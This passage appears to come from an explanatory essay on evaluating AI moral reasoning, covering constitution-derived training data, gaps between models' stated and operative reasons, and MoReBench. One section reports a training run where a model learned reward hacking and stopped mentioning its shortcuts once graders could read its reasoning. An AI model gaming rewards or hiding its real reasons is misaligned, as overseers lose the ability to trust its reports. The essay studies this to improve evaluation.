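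In the Anthropic examples, Claude decides what the constitution implies for each case. If it misreads a section, the mistake becomes part of the training target and may recur in every example based on that section. Unlike a crowd worker who misreads one scenario, a model is likely to make the same error thousands of times.

Principles leave plenty of room for such errors. "Respect other people's time" could support the boss or the client, and particularists would add that it may not count the same way in every case. Anthropic generated more than 300,000 queries in which values conflict, and found thousands of cases where the written specifications for models contradicted themselves or were open to interpretation. A model can also agree with a principle without applying it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now old, that compared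 the values they endorsed in the abstract with their judgements on concrete cases. The models' stated values explained 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

Still, criteria have an advantage over verdicts. People who disagree about the phone calls can agree that a good answer should mention the possible emergency, as the similar scores for opposite conclusions suggest. Critics can also object to a particular criterion or weight, which they can't do when the only label is "wrong".

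### Stated reasons and operative reasons

The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict. The study of photographs described earlier found explanations that relied on images which hardly affected the models' ratings. MINT Lab reports a 2025 study of trolley problems in which models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards. At least one of those accounts must have been incomplete. In MoReBench, scores for reasoning and for final answers were only loosely correlated across models (0.47 with the correction for length and 0.21 without it), and neither correlation was statistically significant.

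Training can widen this gap. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a search for shortcuts in a training run where the grader could see the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a high score without properly doing the task. If a grader marks down reasoning that admits to a shortcut, the model can score better by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

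During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

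This was one small run, not part of any released model, and it wasn't about ethics. But the same thing could happen to a model rewarded for reasoning that mentions the client, the emergency and the promise. It could learn to write about all three while its verdict still depended on something else, such as how the question was worded. MoReBench's criteria are therefore safer as a test than as a reward for the reasoning a model writes before answering. Keeping that reasoning out of the reward calculation also takes care. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error, which went unnoticed for a long time, had exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning to the reward calculation.

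Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem because the models imitated explanations addressed to the user and had no separate reasoning to grade. Imitation doesn't guarantee sincerity either, but the models behaved better in unfamiliar tests, which suggests that training on explanations affected more than the models' wording.

Researchers can check a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If a model says that ignoring the calls was wrong because the boss might have had an emergency, they can add the "not urgent" text and ask again. If the model still answers "wrong" but now cites the employee's promise, the possible emergency may never have affected its verdict. The model may also have had two good reasons from the start, so researchers should remove the promise as well. A model that answers "wrong" whatever they remove is probably not relying on any of the reasons it gives. Because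 this check compares verdicts, researchers should keep collecting them.
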